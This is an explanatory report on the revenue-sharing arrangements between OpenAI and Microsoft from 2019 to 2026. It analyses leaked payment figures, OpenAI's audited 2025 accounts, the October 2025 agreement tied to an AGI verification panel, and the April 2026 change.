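# Revenue sharing between OpenAI and Microsoft after the April 2026 agreement

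## How money flowed between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019–2024

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed how they share revenue from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales, while OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030. In identical posts, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) also said that OpenAI's total payments are now capped, but they disclosed neither the cap nor the percentage.

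OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. Microsoft invested that same year and became its largest investor. Microsoft also rents computing power to OpenAI through Azure, its cloud-computing business, and sells OpenAI's models to other companies through the Azure OpenAI service. OpenAI also sells the models directly, to consumers through ChatGPT subscriptions and to software developers through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A business could buy an OpenAI model from either company, and under the old terms that choice determined which company owed the other money.

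### What a revenue share is

A revenue share is a payment set as a percentage of the payer's sales, owed whether or not the payer makes a profit. At a rate of 20%, a company that sells $100 of subscriptions owes $20, even if it spent $150 providing them.

Unlike a revenue share, a dividend goes to shareholders, normally out of profits, and a board can decide not to pay one. Microsoft also held a claim on OpenAI's profits, separate from the revenue share. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the partnership as a possible merger, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the fullest official account of the contracts. It describes OpenAI's for-profit arm as a "capped-profit" company, in which each investor could earn up to a multiple of the sum invested and anything beyond that went to the non-profit.

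Microsoft's target for that capped return was revealed in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. Planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported from the same hearing that a footnote provided for the return to increase by 20% a year from 2025. This increase is separate from the 20% of sales that OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft.

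Companies often set licence fees, the price of permission to use someone else's technology, as a percentage of sales, so these fees can be hard to distinguish from revenue shares. Microsoft's payments to OpenAI looked much like licence fees, because Microsoft sold access to models that OpenAI had developed and passed on part of the proceeds. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft looked less like licence fees, since they came from sales of OpenAI's own technology. They make more sense as part of what Microsoft received for its early money and computing power. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), likewise lists revenue-sharing rights next to equity among the things that cloud companies obtained from the AI developers they backed.

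A cloud bill depends on how much computing a customer uses, regardless of how much the customer earns from it. A free ChatGPT user, for example, increases OpenAI's cloud bill but not the revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

### The four flows

The first flow was Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The CMA's decision confirms $1 billion in July 2019 and $10 billion in January 2023, but redacts the amount for March 2021. GeekWire, drawing on filings in the Musk case, put that round at up to $2 billion, which is consistent with the CMA's total of $13 billion for the three rounds. FTC staff cited a press report of a further $750 million in October 2024, which would bring the total to $13.75 billion.

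Money went back to Microsoft as OpenAI bought computing from Azure. Fortune (2019) noted that some of Microsoft's first $1 billion might return as cloud purchases, and FTC staff later called this pattern "circular spending". The CMA found that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to pay to use them.

Reports differ on how much OpenAI paid for computing in the early years. A Microsoft spokesman told TechTarget in 2019 that none of the $1 billion would take the form of Azure credits, which are vouchers for computing. The Information, a technology news site, later viewed internal data and reported that the deal had included so many credits that OpenAI trained its models practically for free. These accounts could both be true if Microsoft granted the credits on top of the $1 billion, but neither company has explained the discrepancy.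 By 2024 OpenAI was running up large computing bills. According to TechCrunch, as summarized in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, credits still covered much of the cost of training new models, while OpenAI paid mostly cash for inference, the computing that produces answers for users.

The remaining payments were revenue shares. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Microsoft reportedly paid OpenAI about 20% of its sales from the Azure OpenAI service and from its search engine, Bing, which uses OpenAI's models.

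### One $100 sale, by each route

Suppose a customer spends $100 on ChatGPT. OpenAI receives the money, sends about $20 to Microsoft and keeps about $80, from which it must also pay Microsoft for the Azure computing the customer used. OpenAI likewise sends Microsoft about $20 when a developer spends $100 on OpenAI's own API.

If a company instead spends the $100 on the same models through the Azure OpenAI service, it pays Microsoft, which sends about $20 to OpenAI and keeps about $80. Microsoft pays to run the servers, so OpenAI has no computing bill for the sale.

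Whichever company made a sale kept 80% of the price before costs, but OpenAI also paid Microsoft for cloud computing. If a ChatGPT customer paid $100 and Azure charged OpenAI $40 to serve that customer (an invented figure), Microsoft would receive $60, including its $20 revenue share. OpenAI would have $40 left for all its other expenses, including research and salaries. According to leaked documents that newsletter writer Ed Zitron published in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, OpenAI's 2024 spending on Azure inference was more than seven times the revenue share Microsoft received, compared with twice in this example.

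Payments in opposite directions also make the totals easy to misread. If OpenAI sells $300 of ChatGPT subscriptions and Microsoft sells $100 of Azure OpenAI services, a 20% share of each gives gross payments of $60 to Microsoft and $20 to OpenAI, or a net payment of $40 to Microsoft. A report that "Microsoft received $40" would be accurate, but a reader who divided $40 by 20% would conclude that OpenAI had sold only $200 of subscriptions.

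### From one seller to two

In July 2019 OpenAI had no consumer product and did not want one. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for bringing it to market. The joint press release from Microsoft (2019) used the same phrase, but the CMA found that the 2019 contracts went further and made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising the new technology that came out of the partnership. OpenAI still decided what to license, and its co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune that it had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

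Azure also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in an internal email that July that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment. GeekWire found the email among the court filings. None of the 2019 announcements mentions a revenue share.

OpenAI gained its own right to sell in March 2021, when new contracts replaced the first set. The CMA confirms the change, but its published text redacts what OpenAI could sell. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in notes from 2022 that the company was chasing $100 million in revenue, which chief executive Sam Altman had told staff it must reach to justify Microsoft's next investment. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the paid version followed on February 1, 2023.

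The January 2023 agreement set the terms that lasted, with changes, until April 2026. Microsoft (2023) announced that each company could now commercialise the technology independently, and that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. OpenAI (2023) confirmed the exclusive cloud arrangement. Neither post mentioned a revenue share or the size of the investment. According to the CMA's decision, the agreement had a term of about eight years, ending in 2030, gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), and included "mutual revenue-sharing provisions" covering the commercial use of that IP.

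Two of those terms together made Microsoft the only outside seller of OpenAI's models. The licence was exclusive except for the rights OpenAI kept for itself, so no third company could get a similar one. OpenAI also had to host all its models and services on Azure, so Amazon and Google could not offer them from their own data centres. The Information reported in 2026 that for three years Microsoft was the only cloud provider selling OpenAI's models to other businesses, but that businesses bought more access from OpenAI directly. If so, most of that business spending went to OpenAI, which owed Microsoft a share of it.

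Microsoft loosened the exclusivity in January 2025. OpenAI could now rent new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it, but its API stayed exclusive to Azure.

### Where the 20% figure comes from

Neither company has published the revenue-share rate. Zitron traces the 20% figure to a report by The Information in October 2024. The Verge, which Zitron quotes, later cited unnamed sources who said that Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT and the API, and paid OpenAI 20% of its own revenue from the Azure OpenAI service. TechCrunch reported that Microsoft also shared revenue from Bing, and put the rate at "roughly" 20%. When the companies announced in April 2026 that OpenAI would keep paying "the same percentage", a source told CNBC that this meant 20%, according to Quartz (2026).

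Several outlets reported the same rate for OpenAI over eighteen months. The evidence for Microsoft's rate is thinner, and no outlet specified which part of Bing's revenue counted. There is no doubt that the payments existed. Microsoft (2025) stated that the companies had revenue-sharing agreements "that flow both ways", and a joint statement by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft in February 2026 added that the arrangement had "always" covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

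| Term before April 2026 | Published by the companies or a regulator | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of payments | Both ways, according to Microsoft and the CMA | Same |
| Rate of OpenAI's payments | No figure | 20% |
| Rate of Microsoft's payments | No figure | About 20% |
| Sales on which OpenAI paid | Included partnerships with other cloud providers, according to OpenAI and Microsoft | ChatGPT and the API |
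| Sales on which Microsoft paid | Commercial use of OpenAI's IP, according to the CMA | Azure OpenAI service and Bing |

The starting date is also uncertain. The CMA lists the revenue-sharing provisions among the partnership's main features but does not say whether they came from the 2019, 2021 or 2023 contract. Zitron's documents record payments from OpenAI in the first quarter of 2024, so the arrangement was in effect by then.

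### What AGI would have changed

From the beginning, the contracts put artificial general intelligence (AGI) off limits to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". In 2019 OpenAI offered Microsoft only its "pre-AGI" technologies, and the CMA confirms that the 2023 licence still excluded certain IP relating to AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI.

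Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the declaration would have ended Microsoft's existing licences. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had and risked losing only later ones. The second account fits the CMA's description better, since a licence that excludes AGI would not necessarily end when AGI is achieved.

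The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test for AGI, because the charter's definition was too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would have reached AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, under the capped returns described above. On this reading, OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until its technology could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors in full. Neither company has published the clause.

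For these years, it is harder to establish whether a declaration of AGI would also have ended the revenue share. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* reported that OpenAI's website excluded AGI from "IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", and a revenue share could well count as a commercial term. The companies made the link explicit only in October 2025, when OpenAI announced that the revenue share would last until an expert panel verified AGI.

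## What the two companies paid each other in 2024 and 2025

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published what they paid each other at the time. The available figures come from two leaks to Ed Zitron and are hard to reconcile. Quarterly figures leaked in November 2025 show that Microsoft received about $866 million from OpenAI in the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in June 2026, show revenue of $13.07 billion for all of 2025, and a 20% share of that would be $2.6 billion.

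### The November 2025 leak

Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* gives leaked figures over seven quarters for the revenue share Microsoft received from OpenAI and for OpenAI's spending on Azure inference.

| Quarter | Revenue share received by Microsoft (leaked) | Azure inference spending (leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $77.3 million | $546.8 million |
| April–June 2024 | $109.5 million | $748.3 million |
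| July–September 2024 | $139.2 million | $1.005 billion |
| October–December 2024 | $167.8 million | $1.467 billion |
| **2024 total** | **$493.8 million** | **$3.767 billion** |
| January–March 2025 | $206.4 million | $2.075 billion |
| April–June 2025 | $248.3 million | $2.947 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $411.1 million | $3.648 billion |
| **First nine months of 2025** | **$865.9 million** | **$8.67 billion** |

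Microsoft's receipts for the first half of 2025 total $454.7 million. Zitron later added a note that the amounts are on an accrual basis, so each is recorded in the quarter in which OpenAI incurred it, regardless of when the cash was paid.

Outside checks on these figures were limited. Zitron discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and wrote that both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. However, Briefly's *OpenAI has spent $12B on inference with Microsoft*, a digest of another outlet's story, reports that a Microsoft spokesperson told the Financial Times that "the numbers aren't quite right". The spokesperson could have meant that the figures were wrong, or that they were correct but left something out. TechCrunch's source supported the second reading by saying, according to The Decoder, that the figures were net, with Microsoft's payments to OpenAI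 already subtracted.

Zitron instead assumed the figures were 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which implied sales of at least $2.47 billion in 2024 and $2.27 billion in the first half of 2025. Press reports had put those sales at $3.7 billion and $4.3 billion. Zitron could not explain the difference and came to doubt the reported revenue. According to Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, by April 2026 Zitron was arguing that revenue of $13 billion for 2025 was very unlikely, because OpenAI would have needed to make $8 billion of it in a single quarter.

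### The audited accounts for 2025

Two months later Zitron published figures that contradicted this argument. According to the audited documents described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The press reports had been right about 2024, and investor documents from the summer of 2025 had projected $13 billion in sales for that year (Fortune, 2025).

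These accounts are better evidence than the November figures because outside auditors had examined them and the Financial Times verified them independently. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), the newspaper cited people familiar with the matter as confirming the numbers. But the figures were leaked, and OpenAI had not released the accounts. In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) preferred to reserve judgment until a stock market listing produced final versions.

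Microsoft's large shareholding in OpenAI makes it a related party, and accounting rules require OpenAI to disclose its dealings with related parties. OpenAI's accounts divide its 2025 expenses to Microsoft into four lines.

| Expense line, 2025 | To Microsoft (leaked) | OpenAI's total (leaked) | Microsoft's portion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59 billion | $19.18 billion | 55% |
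| Cost of revenue | $6.047 billion | $7.5 billion | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $527 million | $5.73 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $42 million | $1.57 billion | 3% |
| **Total** | **$17.2 billion** | **$34 billion** | **51%** |

About half of OpenAI's 2025 spending therefore went to Microsoft, mostly for computing. Zitron believes the research line mainly reflects the cost of training models. Microsoft's later disclosure of $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI also combines cloud bills and revenue share, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

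The $17.2 billion is also an expense, which can differ from the cash OpenAI paid during the year. OpenAI ended 2025 owing Microsoft $3.64 billion, plus $79 million in smaller liabilities, so some of the year's expenses may still have been unpaid. Quartz (2026) called the $17.2 billion "total payments", and Zitron also wrote that OpenAI "paid" it.

A rough check on the total comes from The Information, which estimated that Microsoft had generated more than $30 billion in revenue from OpenAI's technology and spending over three years. Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI* attributed up to $23 billion of this to OpenAI's server rentals between 2023 and 2025. If $2.6 billion of the $17.2 billion was revenue share, at most $14.6 billion was for computing in 2025. That would leave about $8.4 billion of rentals for 2023 and 2024 together, which is plausible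 because OpenAI spent $3.8 billion on Azure inference alone in 2024.

### Where the revenue share sits in the accounts

In Zitron's reporting, none of the four lines is labelled as revenue share. The revenue share most likely belongs in cost of revenue, the line for what a company spends directly on delivering its products. *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, notes that standard US accounting would put it there.

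OpenAI's cost of revenue was large enough to include the full 20%. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report by The Information that OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025. The rest of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, $3 billion, is enough for a revenue share of $2.6 billion and some smaller costs. This does not prove that OpenAI owed that much, since customer support and other expenses could also account for the $3 billion.

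The inference figures are harder to reconcile. According to the November leak, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on Azure inference in nine months, but its expenses to Microsoft outside research were only $6.6 billion for the whole year. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that OpenAI counts free users' computing as marketing, since free access is its main form of advertising. That cannot account for much of the Azure bill, because only $527 million of OpenAI's marketing expenses went to Microsoft.

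If both sets of documents are correct, at least $2 billion of the leaked inference spending must therefore be counted under research. The amount rises to about $4.7 billion if cost of revenue also includes a $2.6 billion revenue share. This is possible because researchers also run models, for example to test them or to generate training data. The leaks may also conflict on more than the revenue share.

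### The $303 million from Microsoft

The same accounts show that OpenAI received $303 million from Microsoft in 2025. Zitron wrote only that Microsoft "paid" this amount, and listed it alongside $867 million from SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, counted both sums as part of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue, but Zitron did not say they were included in that figure.

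The $303 million is also not labeled as a revenue share in the accounts, as reported. It could be Microsoft's payment of 20% of sales from the Azure OpenAI service and Bing, or it could include ordinary purchases of OpenAI's products. Microsoft's own filings do little to clarify this. The accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky called Microsoft's disclosure about OpenAI "very selective" in the newsletter *Deep Quarry*.

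The $303 million is about what a revenue share would produce. In June 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's cut of Azure OpenAI sales made up 5% of its $3.4 billion in annualized revenue. That is $170 million a year, which implies Azure OpenAI sales of $850 million at a 20% rate. A rise from $170 million to $303 million would be slower than the growth in OpenAI's own sales, but businesses were buying more from OpenAI directly than from Microsoft.

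### A gap of $405 million

The comparison is clearest for the first half of 2025, when OpenAI reportedly had $4.3 billion in revenue. A 20% share would have been $860 million, but the leaked figure for Microsoft's share is $454.7 million, about $405 million less and only 10.6% of revenue.

The 2024 payment also fell short of a 20% share, but by less. Microsoft received $493.8 million, according to the leaked figures, or 13.3% of OpenAI's $3.7 billion revenue. A 20% share would have been $740 million, about $246 million more.

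If the leaked figures are net of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, as TechCrunch's source said, the gap should equal what Microsoft owed OpenAI. That comes close to explaining the 2024 gap of about $246 million. The Azure OpenAI service was bringing OpenAI about $170 million a year by the middle of 2024, and Bing could have supplied much of the remaining $76 million.

This explanation does not account for the 2025 gap if the $303 million is all that Microsoft owed. Even if Microsoft had owed the whole amount by June, about $100 million of the first-half gap would remain unexplained. If the amount were spread evenly over the year, about $150 million would fall in the first half, leaving more than $250 million unexplained.

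Netting could still explain the whole gap if Microsoft owed OpenAI more than the $303 million shown in the accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that Microsoft owed $800 million for the year and OpenAI subtracted $500 million of it from its own revenue-share bill. The accounts would then show only the remaining $300 million as money from Microsoft, and the leaked revenue share would be low for the reason TechCrunch's source gave.

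Microsoft might have had enough sales to owe that much. By The Information's estimates, roughly $7 billion of Microsoft's OpenAI-related revenue over three years did not come from renting servers, and 20% of that is $1.4 billion. But some of the $7 billion probably came from products on which Microsoft owed OpenAI nothing. To account for the whole gap, Microsoft would have needed about $2 billion in qualifying sales in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the pace of its Azure OpenAI sales a year earlier. The published figures do not show that OpenAI split the payments this way.

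A payment delay of about six months would fit the numbers well. Press reports put OpenAI's monthly revenue at about $167 million in December 2023 and $283 million by mid-2024. Those figures suggest sales of roughly $1.4 billion in the first half of 2024, which leaves $2.3 billion for the second half. Twenty percent of $2.3 billion is $460 million, almost exactly what Microsoft received in the first half of 2025.

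But Zitron notes that the documents use accrual accounting, so a revenue share on 2024 sales would appear in 2024 no matter when OpenAI paid it. Late payment is therefore possible only if he misunderstood the documents' accounting basis. The figures also show no sign of OpenAI catching up. Sevilla and colleagues report that its monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025, so a full 20% for the third quarter would have been about $600 million or more, but Microsoft received $411 million.

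The Information wrote in 2024 that Microsoft could take a cut of "some" of OpenAI's direct sales, so some sales may have been exempt. The exempt sales would have to make up a third of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and nearly half in the first half of 2025. But the revenue share reportedly covered both of OpenAI's main products, ChatGPT and the API.

Exempting the money from SoftBank and Microsoft, the most obvious candidate, would not fully explain the first-half gap. Together they paid OpenAI $1.17 billion in 2025, and 20% of that is $234 million for the full year, well short of the gap. In June 2025, OpenAI told CNBC that it had reached $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, excluding licensing income from Microsoft and large one-time deals. A 20% share of that would be about $500 million a quarter, twice what Microsoft received from April to June.

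If OpenAI reported its revenue after subtracting Microsoft's share, the gap would grow to about $620 million. Revenue of $4.3 billion after a 20% deduction implies original sales of nearly $5.4 billion, on which OpenAI would owe almost $1.1 billion.

If OpenAI counted the full value of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI sales as its own revenue, the $4.3 billion would include sales on which it owed Microsoft nothing. There is no sign that it did this. The Information's 2024 figure included only OpenAI's cut of those sales. In a leaked memo reported by Gizmodo, OpenAI executive Denise Dresser also criticized Anthropic for "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Google and Amazon.

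Netting is the best-supported explanation, because a source described the figures as net and the 2024 amounts nearly match. For 2025, netting explains only part of the gap unless the $303 million leaves out some of what Microsoft owed. Netting and exemptions together would also explain only part of it if both amounts were spread evenly over the year. Subtracting half of the $303 million and half of the $234 million from $860 million leaves about $590 million, which is about $137 million more than Microsoft received.

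### How much OpenAI owed for 2025

OpenAI's payments for 2025 probably came to between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion. The lower figure is the leaked $866 million for nine months plus a fourth quarter equal to the third. If the leaked amounts are net and Microsoft owed OpenAI $303 million, OpenAI's gross payments would be at least $1.6 billion. The upper figure applies the reported 20% rate to all of OpenAI's audited revenue. The upper figure is the better estimate of gross payments because Microsoft disputed the leaked amounts and one source said they were net.

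Either amount would have been a significant cost to OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had about $6 billion in revenue between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were its leading models. They estimated that it roughly broke even after paying for computing, staff, marketing and administration, but before research and the revenue share. A 20% payment to Microsoft would have cost it another $1.2 billion, and a payment at the 10.6% rate implied by the leaked figures for early 2025 would have cost about $640 million.

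## The October 2025 agreement and its link to artificial general intelligence

OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to reduce its payments to Microsoft. It wanted to turn its capped-profit arm into a more conventional company, which required the consent of Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder. The talks took nearly a year, and Microsoft was the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors, according to the Bloomberg story *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* (Ford and Ghaffary, 2025).

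### The smaller share that OpenAI projected

On May 6, 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had shown investors projections in which Microsoft's share of its revenue fell by at least half by the end of the decade. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Reduce Revenue Sharing With Microsoft* reported that OpenAI was then sharing 20% of its revenue with Microsoft and projected sharing 10% with all its partners combined by 2030. Microsoft had not agreed to the reduction, according to a person who had spoken with one of its negotiators.

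By September 12 the projection was lower still. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to share about 8% of its revenue with commercial partners, mainly Microsoft, by the end of the decade, and would keep more than $50 billion in extra revenue as a result. Reuters' *OpenAI to share 8% of its revenue with Microsoft, partners* (2025) said it was unclear whether the $50 billion was annual or cumulative. It is cumulative, because the original report describes it as what OpenAI would keep "through 2030".

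Saving $50 billion depended on very fast growth. Even if the whole 12-point cut had applied from the start, OpenAI would have needed about $417 billion in sales to save that much (calculated). The same cut would have saved about $1.6 billion on its leaked 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion.

In return, Microsoft was to get a third of the restructured company but no board seat, according to unnamed sources cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*. OpenAI had reason to settle because billions of dollars promised by SoftBank depended on the restructuring, Tom's Hardware noted. Relations were once so bad that OpenAI considered going to antitrust regulators, according to Capital Brief.

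AGI was another sticking point. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would use its power to declare AGI early, based on one impressive model.

### What the companies agreed

The companies announced a settlement on October 28, 2025. In near-identical posts, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) said the revenue share would remain "until the expert panel verifies AGI", with payments made over a longer period. Neither post gave a percentage. People familiar with the matter told Ford and Ghaffary that Microsoft would still receive 20%, so OpenAI did not get the reduction it had projected.

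Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI Group PBC, the new for-profit company, a stake the companies valued at about $135 billion. Its stake was 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds diluted existing owners. That is close to the one-third stake it was reportedly going to get for accepting a smaller revenue share. If the unnamed sources were right on both occasions, Microsoft got roughly the stake it had been discussing and also kept its 20% share of revenue.

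Owning part of OpenAI makes the revenue share worth less to Microsoft. When OpenAI pays Microsoft $100, Microsoft bears about $27 of that as a part owner, so its net gain is about $73 before tax (calculated). Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI on March 31, 2026, and had by then paid in $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to its quarterly filing as described in om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

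OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but the companies did not say over how many years. The sum is more than fourteen times OpenAI's 2025 expenses to Microsoft, which were $17.2 billion according to leaked figures. Microsoft in turn gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing business.

A dollar of Azure spending is worth less to Microsoft than a dollar of revenue share, because Microsoft has to build and run data centers to earn the Azure dollar. But the Azure commitment is a fixed sum, while the revenue share rises and falls with OpenAI's sales. In their posts, the companies also attached no AGI condition to the Azure purchases.

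### Paying later

Zitron wrote in November 2025 that it was unclear what "a longer period of time" meant. Ford and Ghaffary's sources had said only that OpenAI could "pay more later". In February 2026, The Information's newsletter *Meta and Nvidia Sign Strategic Partnership* (2026) explained more fully that OpenAI could defer some payments to years after the one in which it earned the revenue.

Suppose that OpenAI sells $20 billion in a year and owes Microsoft $4 billion. It might pay $2.5 billion that year and the other $1.5 billion three years later. The rate is still 20%, but money is worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the late payment is worth about $1.1 billion today, so the effective rate is about 18%. The amounts and the discount rate are invented, and the calculation assumes that Microsoft charges no interest on the delay. Neither company has disclosed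 whether it does.

The delay helped OpenAI, which was short of cash. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to use up $9 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in 2026, and not to generate cash until 2030. OpenAI also projected more than $13 billion in revenue-share payments across 2026 and 2027, mostly to Microsoft.

Deferral also makes OpenAI's cash payments an unreliable measure of its sales, because a low payment could mean that OpenAI had postponed part of what it owed. Its accrual accounts would still show the full cost in the year of the sale, with the unpaid part as a debt to Microsoft.

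### 2030 or 2032?

Several publications state that the October agreement extended OpenAI's payments to 2032. The claim appears to come from the same February newsletter, which reported that the companies had agreed to continue the 20% share "till 2032" instead of 2030. Lahiri (2026) repeated the claim the same day in *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032*, and Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* lists the extension as part of the deal.

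The companies' posts do not support this. They give 2032 as the end date for Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products, but no end year for the revenue share. On Microsoft's (2025) earnings call the day after the announcement, chief executive Satya Nadella said that the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030", and listed the 2032 date separately.

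A podcast interview two days later added to the confusion. In BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, the investor Brad Gerstner told Nadella and Sam Altman that both Azure's exclusivity and the revenue share ran until 2032. Altman corrected the date for exclusivity to 2030. Nadella replied that the revenue share lasted until AGI or "till the end of the term", without correcting the 2032 date.

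That term most likely ended in 2030, when, according to Britain's competition authority, the 2023 agreement was already due to end. The Information may have seen an unpublished contract clause. 2032 may also have been the deadline for OpenAI to finish paying what it owed on sales through 2030, which would fit the longer payment period, but no source confirms this. On the public evidence, the revenue share was to end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

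### What an AGI verdict would have done

Under the October terms, OpenAI first had to declare that it had reached AGI. The companies described no other way to start the process, so Microsoft could not have triggered it by building AGI itself. An independent panel of experts would then decide whether OpenAI was right. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would owe no revenue share on later sales; otherwise, it would keep paying.

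For example, again using invented figures, if OpenAI had $60 billion in revenue in 2028, spread evenly over the year, and the panel verified AGI on June 30, OpenAI would have owed $6 billion for the first half of the year and nothing for the second half, or for 2029 and 2030. It might still have had to pay amounts deferred from earlier years, but the companies did not say what would happen to those.

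Microsoft would have lost more than the revenue share:

| Term | Without a verdict | After the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments | Through 2030, according to Nadella | End |
| Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Through 2030, according to Nadella | Ends |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Through 2030 | End |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI, but no longer exclusive |
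| Microsoft's 27% stake | No end date | No change announced |
| OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment | Period not disclosed | No change announced |

The October agreement protected Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology better than its share of OpenAI's revenue. Unlike the 2023 licence, it let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models after a verdict that artificial general intelligence had been reached, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would stop.

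The companies did not name the panel's members or say how they would choose them, what evidence the panel would examine or whether either side could appeal. Gerstner compared the panel to a jury that the two companies would select and that would have to decide fairly quickly. Neither Altman nor Nadella disputed this, and both said it was good to have a process.

### Why the end date was hard to value

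The posts did not define AGI. On the earnings call, Nadella referred to AGI "as defined, at least, by us in our contract", but neither company published that definition. It is also unclear whether the reported $100 billion profit test from 2023 was still in force. PPC Land pointed out that researchers have no agreed definition or measure of AGI that a panel could use.

Nadella described the abilities of AI systems as "jagged", meaning that a model can be superb at one task and weak at another. Two experts could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it met the definition in OpenAI's charter, depending on which jobs they counted and how reliably they expected the model to do them.

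Small differences of opinion about AGI could change the value of the payments enormously. Suppose that OpenAI owed $10 billion a year for five years, or $50 billion in all. If there were a 10% chance at the start of each year that a verdict would end the payments, Microsoft could expect to collect about $37 billion. With a 30% chance each year, it could expect only about $19 billion. (These are calculations from invented inputs, before any discount for late payment.)

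This would have made it hard for OpenAI to buy its way out of the payments. Nadella told investors that AGI, as the contract defined it, would not arrive "anytime soon", while Gerstner said Altman had sounded more optimistic. Microsoft would want at least $37 billion to give up the payments if it believed the 10% figure, but OpenAI would offer no more than $19 billion if it believed the 30% figure. The companies could therefore fail to agree on a price even if both were honest about their forecasts.

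Neither company could simply multiply a sales forecast by the chance of a verdict, because the two were linked. Better models would probably increase OpenAI's sales and also bring AGI closer, so a verdict was most likely in the years with the largest potential payments. OpenAI could also choose when to declare AGI. It had the most to gain from doing so just as its sales were starting to grow quickly, and the panel was Microsoft's main protection against that.

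On the earnings call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley noted that the OpenAI agreement still included AGI and asked whether AGI could weaken Microsoft's position. Nadella answered that the new terms created "more certainty" about Microsoft's IP rights, but did not mention the revenue share. Microsoft's shares had risen as much as 4.2% on the day of the announcement, according to Ford and Ghaffary, who wrote that many on Wall Street had seen the relationship with OpenAI as a serious uncertainty. Six months later, the companies dropped the AGI condition on OpenAI's payments.

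### What stayed in place

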